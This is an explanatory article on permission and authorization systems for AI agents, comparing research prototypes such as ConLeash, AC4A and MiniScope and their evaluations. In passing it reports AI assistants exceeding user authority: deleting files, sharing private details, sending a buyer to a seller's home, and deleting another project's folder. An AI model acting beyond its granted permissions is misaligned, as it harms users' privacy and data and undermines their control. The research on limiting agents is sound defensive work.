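None of these cases shows how common such failures are. The keyboard sale was a single incident, though the Guardian, Android Authority and Fortune all covered it. In the Fortune article, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Sataua (2026) used the sale to ask how much access assistants should have. People had downloaded Muse three million times by then, but the download count doesn't show how many users had let it sell things. Muse may have given thousands of sellers' addresses to buyers, as those sellers wished.

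The number of failures is just as uncertain. Yue noticed the deletions because she was watching, and Robb found out about the sale a day late. Someone whose assistant includes one private detail in an otherwise good email may never find out. Among the file-damage reports where the researchers could tell whether the user had noticed, 8% of the affected users remained unaware. Those cases are public only because security researchers described them.

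The reports also cannot be used to rank the products by safety. Claude Code appears in 97 of the 290 reports and Codex in 61, but an equally safe product will have more reports if it has more users or if its users report faults more often.

The companies are best placed to calculate a rate, because they know how many actions their assistants take. Anthropic has published how often programmers refuse a request. For an email assistant, a more useful figure would be how often people regret an action that they approved or that went ahead without a prompt. A company could estimate this by showing volunteers a random sample of their assistant's past actions and asking which ones they would have stopped.

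## Prototypes that narrow and revise permissions during use

Commercial assistants offer little between constant prompts and a reviewing model that users can barely control. Researchers have proposed many alternatives. Michael and Roesner sorted 21 of them by how the user states a rule, how the system works out the rule it applies, and what enforces it:

| Question | Answers, from least user control to most |
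|---|---|
| How does the user state a rule? | Not at all; in plain language; by labelling data private or public; by picking from fixed options; by filling in structured rules; by writing any program she likes |
| How does the system derive the rule it applies? | An AI model predicts it; an AI model translates her words; ordinary code translates her choices; the system uses her rule as written |
| What enforces the rule? | The agent's own compliance; an outside tool provider; a reviewing AI model; code that an AI model writes for each task; code that an AI model writes once; ordinary code; the user |

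A setup form like the one in Yan's experiment belongs with the fixed options.

Twelve of the 21 systems try to save the user effort. Eleven use formal rules, written in a notation precise enough for a program to reason about. Twelve have deterministic enforcement, meaning that ordinary code or the user, not an AI model, decides whether an action is allowed. Among the low-effort systems, five also have deterministic enforcement and two have formal rules, but none of the 21 has all three. Low effort and formal rules are hard to combine because when someone types a sentence in plain English, a language model has to work out exactly what the rule should be. Michael and Roesner still think a single system could have all three, since several already combine deterministic enforcement with one of the other two.

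Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other systems turn a user's answer to a prompt into a lasting rule that she can't prevent or undo. Commercial assistants are generally better at letting users change or withdraw permissions.

### How ConLeash checks a tool call

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, describe ConLeash, which is not among the 21. It sits between the assistant and its tools and checks every call:

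1. Before or during a session, the user can type firm prohibitions in plain language. A language model translates each one into a formal rule. A separate request to the model produces test cases, and if the rule fails any of them, the model tries again.
2. When the assistant calls a tool, the language model summarises the call as a boundary with four parts: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (such as read, write or delete).
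3. Ordinary code compares this boundary with the user's rules. ConLeash blocks a call that breaks a prohibition, runs a call that fits inside an approved boundary, and asks the user about anything else.
4. The prompt offers permissions of different widths, such as one file, its folder or the folder above. The user's choice can become a rule for later calls.

A call fits inside an approved boundary only if all four parts fit:

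call ⊑ rule ⇔ (source ⊑ source′) ∧ (destination ⊑ destination′) ∧ (sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′) ∧ (effects ⊑ effects′)

The symbol ⊑ means "fits inside", and the primes mark the parts of the approved rule. For example, a file fits inside its folder, and {read} fits inside {read, write} but not the other way round. If several rules cover a call, the narrowest one applies. If the narrowest rules conflict, ConLeash prompts the user.

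Li and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that answers a product inquiry by email. At the start, the user types "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". When the assistant wants to search for prices, she lets it read anything in the sales folder. The approved boundary now has the sales folder as its source and the assistant's working memory as its destination, and it covers only reading data that isn't sensitive. Three later calls get three different results:

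- A second search of the sales folder fits on all four parts, so it runs without a prompt.
- A search of the whole /home/ directory has a wider source than the sales folder. It fails on that part alone, so ConLeash asks.
- The assistant compresses a sensitive file that it found in /home/ and tries to email the archive to an outside address. ConLeash has carried the "sensitive" label over from the file to the archive. The email breaks the prohibition, and ConLeash blocks it without asking.

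An ordinary "Always allow" setting would have let all three run, because the user had already approved the search and email tools. The prohibition would have held even if she had carelessly approved the search of /home/. This is an advantage because people in Yan's experiment often approved actions they had earlier said should never happen.

### The wedding guest's email under ConLeash

With ConLeash, when the assistant first tried to send the wedding guest's itinerary to the airline, she could approve that attachment for that recipient only. ConLeash would prompt her again before the assistant forwarded it to the other guests, whereas "allow" on her setup form covered both.

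Her brother's operation is harder for ConLeash to handle. Of the five parameters of contextual integrity, a ConLeash boundary captures the recipient fairly well and the type of information very crudely, as either sensitive or not. It doesn't record whom the information is about or the terms on which her brother shared it.

Suppose she had marked his email as sensitive. Under ConLeash's published rules, the label follows the data, so the assistant's working memory becomes sensitive once it reads the email. A prohibition on sending sensitive data to outsiders would then block both the request for a step-free room and the message to the family. Without that prohibition, whether his secret stayed private would depend on which recipients she had approved and for what. If she had already allowed the assistant to send sensitive data to the group thread, nothing would stop the message. Li and colleagues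 didn't test a case like this.

### How well ConLeash catches escalations

To evaluate ConLeash, Li and colleagues used a language model to generate 984 sequences of tool calls for 13 MCP servers, including Gmail and Slack, and reviewed the results by hand. In 203 sequences, every call stayed within what the user had approved. In 640, a later call went beyond it, and in the other 141, a call broke a prohibition. ConLeash let through 98.3% of the benign calls and caught 99.4% of the escalations.

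The prototype flagged all 1,440 calls that crossed an approved boundary, but blocked only 341 of the 356 that broke a prohibition. Some of these failures involved rules that its notation can't express. For example, it can't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it can't identify external addresses.

These figures mostly measure how accurately ConLeash applies its own definitions. The researchers derived the correct answer for each call by simulating ConLeash's procedure, so a call counted as an escalation if it went outside the approved boundary, whether or not a real user would have minded.

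The researchers also replayed 50 work sessions from six software developers, with 1,435 tool calls. They identified 291 boundary crossings, of which ConLeash detected 278 (95.5%) and Claude Code's Auto mode stopped six. The researchers acknowledge that Auto is designed to judge whether an action is dangerous in itself, not whether it goes beyond what the user has approved. In one session, for example, an assistant working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and Auto allowed it as a routine file operation.

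The sessions also suggest how often ConLeash might interrupt people. About one call in five crossed a boundary, or roughly six per session. Users could reduce the interruptions by approving wider boundaries, but some false alarms would add to them. Li and colleagues don't report false alarms for these sessions.

ConLeash is also slow. The language model takes 4.69 seconds to classify a call, and comparing the call with the rules takes another 8.2 milliseconds. The checks would add about a minute to a task with a dozen calls. The researchers expect that preparing and storing classifications in advance would remove most of this delay.

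The design also assumes that the MCP servers are not malicious and that nobody attacks ConLeash or the computer's operating system. These assumptions are normal for a prototype, but an assistant that finds new tools by itself may well connect to a malicious one.

### Sixteen people and narrower permissions

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, nine of whom used AI agents at least daily. Each person went through three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. In one task, the assistant emailed a project update to a client's engineers, as requested, and then tried to send confidential revenue figures to a contractor and a vendor.

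With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash then ran 41.9% of tool calls without asking, because an earlier approval covered them. People in Yan's experiment were reluctant to decide in advance about a whole category, such as sending. They may be more willing to accept a lasting rule when it is narrow and they can see the case that prompted it. The two studies differ too much to be sure, but the ConLeash result is the most encouraging one for proposing rules during use.

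Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. They also rated their understanding of what they were authorising higher with ConLeash (a median of 5 out of 5) than with the ordinary buttons (4). Neither result shows that ConLeash protected them better. Participants in Yan's experiment felt in control whether or not they were well protected, and one of the ConLeash researchers moderated every session of this study, which may have encouraged favourable answers. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the staged escalations participants refused, which would have been the most useful comparison with Yan's results.

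In three further tasks, participants typed their own prohibitions and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

This is a good result for translation, but the tasks told participants what to protect. For example, one folder contained a private tax document, and participants had to write a rule forbidding the agent to read it. When setting up a real assistant, the wedding guest would have to think of the danger herself. Few people would think to write "don't mention my brother's operation in the group thread" before the brother had written.

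### Limiting access to one month of a calendar

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data instead of tools. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for July 2026. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a year includes its months and their days.

The user can write a permission in plain language, such as "The assistant may look at my July schedule." A language model turns this into a formal permission, which she can check and edit before it takes effect. She can also build permissions from menus, see the active ones in a list and remove them at any time.

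When the assistant makes a call, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A refuses it and shows the user what is missing. She can choose what the assistant does after a refusal:

- Ask: it asks her for the missing permission.
- Skip: it suggests a way round the problem or asks how to proceed.
- Infer: a language model drafts the missing permission for her approval.
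- YOLO: a language model drafts the permission and grants it without asking. Sharma and Grossman say this mode is not secure and suit it to experiments or later auditing.

In a demonstration of AC4A with Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet, the user let the assistant read her calendar for June 2026. AC4A blocked it from reading July and from adding an event in June. When the assistant found a flight, it needed permission to book that particular flight, and then another permission to read the credit card details. The same permissions worked when the assistant used a web browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page with dark boxes before the assistant saw them.

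This is much finer control than Gmail's scopes offer. But the demonstration only shows that AC4A can enforce permissions. Sharma and Grossman created the permissions by hand and deliberately triggered the requests AC4A should block. They ran no user study and measured no error rates, so it's unclear how often the plain-language translation is right or whether people would notice when it's wrong.

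Somebody also has to describe every application to AC4A, including which data each tool or part of a web page exposes. A mistake in the description can block useful work or let the assistant see too much. The researchers described Outlook without Microsoft's help, but descriptions written by outsiders can stop working when a website changes its design. The researchers consider this the system's main practical limitation.

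AC4A also can't stop an assistant from inferring restricted information from data it is allowed to read. An assistant allowed to read only this week's calendar could see that an appointment repeats weekly and learn part of next week's schedule.

Michael and Roesner list AC4A as one of the two systems closest to achieving all three aims. But they don't consider its enforcement deterministic, because it relies on code from each application, and that code could use AI.

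### Finding the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses the OAuth scopes that services already publish. It starts with no access. When the user makes a request, the assistant submits a plan listing the tools it intends to use, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers them. It treats scopes that cover more tools as more sensitive. The user approves any permission she hasn't already granted, and MiniScope blocks calls outside the permissions she has granted.

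Suppose the plan is to read the bride's message and send her a reply. The scopes gmail.readonly and gmail.send would together cover this. So would gmail.modify, but it would also let the assistant move mail to the trash. Granting the least access necessary means choosing the first two.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. For comparison, they asked language models to choose the smallest set of permissions directly. Commercial models were right in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. Ordinary code can do this calculation exactly, so there is little reason to use a language model for it, although newer models would probably do better. The researchers also found six real connectors that had more access than they needed.

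*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's paper doesn't discuss whether a task always has only one smallest set of permissions. If a task could use either of two scopes and neither contains the other, a formula picks between them, and the user might have chosen differently.

The researchers simulated three months of Gmail use to estimate how often MiniScope would interrupt people. It needed confirmation at rates between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of simulated user. The simulation involved no real users, and the researchers assumed that people make sound decisions when they grant permissions. Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt this assumption.

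MiniScope also can't distinguish between calls within a scope. Once the wedding guest has granted gmail.send, the assistant can email anyone. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, and found the same gap. By default, the frameworks control which tools an agent can use but don't authorise each call. ConLeash and AC4A check the details of each call, so they need to know much more about each tool.

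### Turning "delete" into a list of tools

Most users would rather say "never delete anything" than choose between Gmail scopes. To enforce such a rule, a program has to identify which tools delete things. Yan tested how well a language model can do this, separately from the simulated-day experiment.

Three people labelled 120 tools according to what they could do, such as read, send or delete. Yan had selected the tools to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. The language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then labelled the same tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. Yan compared it with three simpler methods:

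| Method | All labels matched exactly | Main action matched |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| OAuth-style scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the language model's instructions. The model matched all the labels for 69.0% of the other 100 tools.

The OAuth-style method did badly because it sorted every tool into "read", "write" or "admin" and then gave it all the labels for that level, which often included the right action along with several wrong ones. These three levels are cruder than Gmail's actual scopes, but the result helps explain why a wizard can't simply translate plain words into scopes.

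Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The language model missed 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. These tools were harder than average to classify, so the error rates may be lower in ordinary use. But Yan's program stores each label after the first classification. If it misses a tool that deletes email, the user's "never" rule will fail every time the assistant uses that tool.

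Sending doubtful cases to the user helped only slightly, reducing missed tools from 14% to 11% but increasing unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

The model was also inconsistent about difficult tools. When Yan had it classify ten of them ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear-cut tools got the same labels every time. Similarly, ConLeash sometimes classifies a later call more strictly than an earlier one of the same kind and asks again unnecessarily.

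Yan didn't test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A wizard could compensate by showing users which tools the classifier has labelled "delete", though they might not recognise a mistake in a list of technical names.

### When one decision becomes a rule

All of these systems have to decide how far one approval should extend. If it covers only the exact action, the system keeps prompting the user, but if it covers much more, she has agreed to things she never considered. Wu and colleagues predict the scope from a person's past decisions, while ConLeash proposes a few broader rules and lets the user choose.

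For files, the broader rule is often obvious. Someone who lets the assistant read two files in a project folder probably won't object to a third. Personal information isn't already grouped in this way. Suppose the wedding guest lets the assistant tell her cousin when she is flying home, and then accepts a proposed rule that it may share her travel dates with other guests. The assistant could then also give the dates to the organiser, who could combine them with her diet and work out that she is pregnant. The rule suits only the first case, although both involve sharing travel dates with a guest.

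In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing designs that involve users in different ways. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from an AI model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No single design worked best in every situation, and designers also had to allow for permission fatigue.

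According to Yan, Janus includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule, but tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Michael and Roesner make the same criticism of systems that save a user's decisions but don't let her reverse them.

Simulated users make it easy to compare many designs, but they can't show how real people would answer. Of these evaluations, only the ConLeash study tested a prototype with real users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating such systems, and argues that researchers should measure how often a system wrongly refuses actions and how much it burdens users, as well as how many attacks it prevents.

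### What remains of the setup form

ConLeash reduces the initial questionnaire to a few firm prohibitions and leaves narrower permissions until the assistant needs them. This suits what people can decide at setup. The wedding guest may know on the first day that she never wants the assistant to buy anything without asking, but she can't yet know which emails it will need for the trip.

Prohibitions are easier to reuse than permissions. A user will usually notice that a prohibition is too strict because the assistant can't finish something, but she may never find out that a permission is too broad. Since people are unlikely to think of all the common prohibitions, a wizard could suggest a few and show examples of what each one would block.

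Designers could also make later decisions easier. For actions the user can undo, Yan suggests replacing the prompt with a short countdown during which they can cancel. Yan hasn't tested this idea, and it would suit archiving a newsletter much better than sending an email.

Permissions that grow during use also need to shrink. ConLeash can't express "allow for today", and AC4A's permissions last until the user removes them. Sharma and Grossman warn that an assistant with permission to change one event could later use that permission to delete another on the same day. A permission that expires after one use would prevent this, but the assistant would have to ask the user again each time.

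Removing a permission can also have less effect than the user expects. If she lets AC4A's assistant read her October calendar and later her calendar for the whole year, both permissions stay on the list. Deleting the October permission then changes nothing, because the permission for the whole year still covers October.
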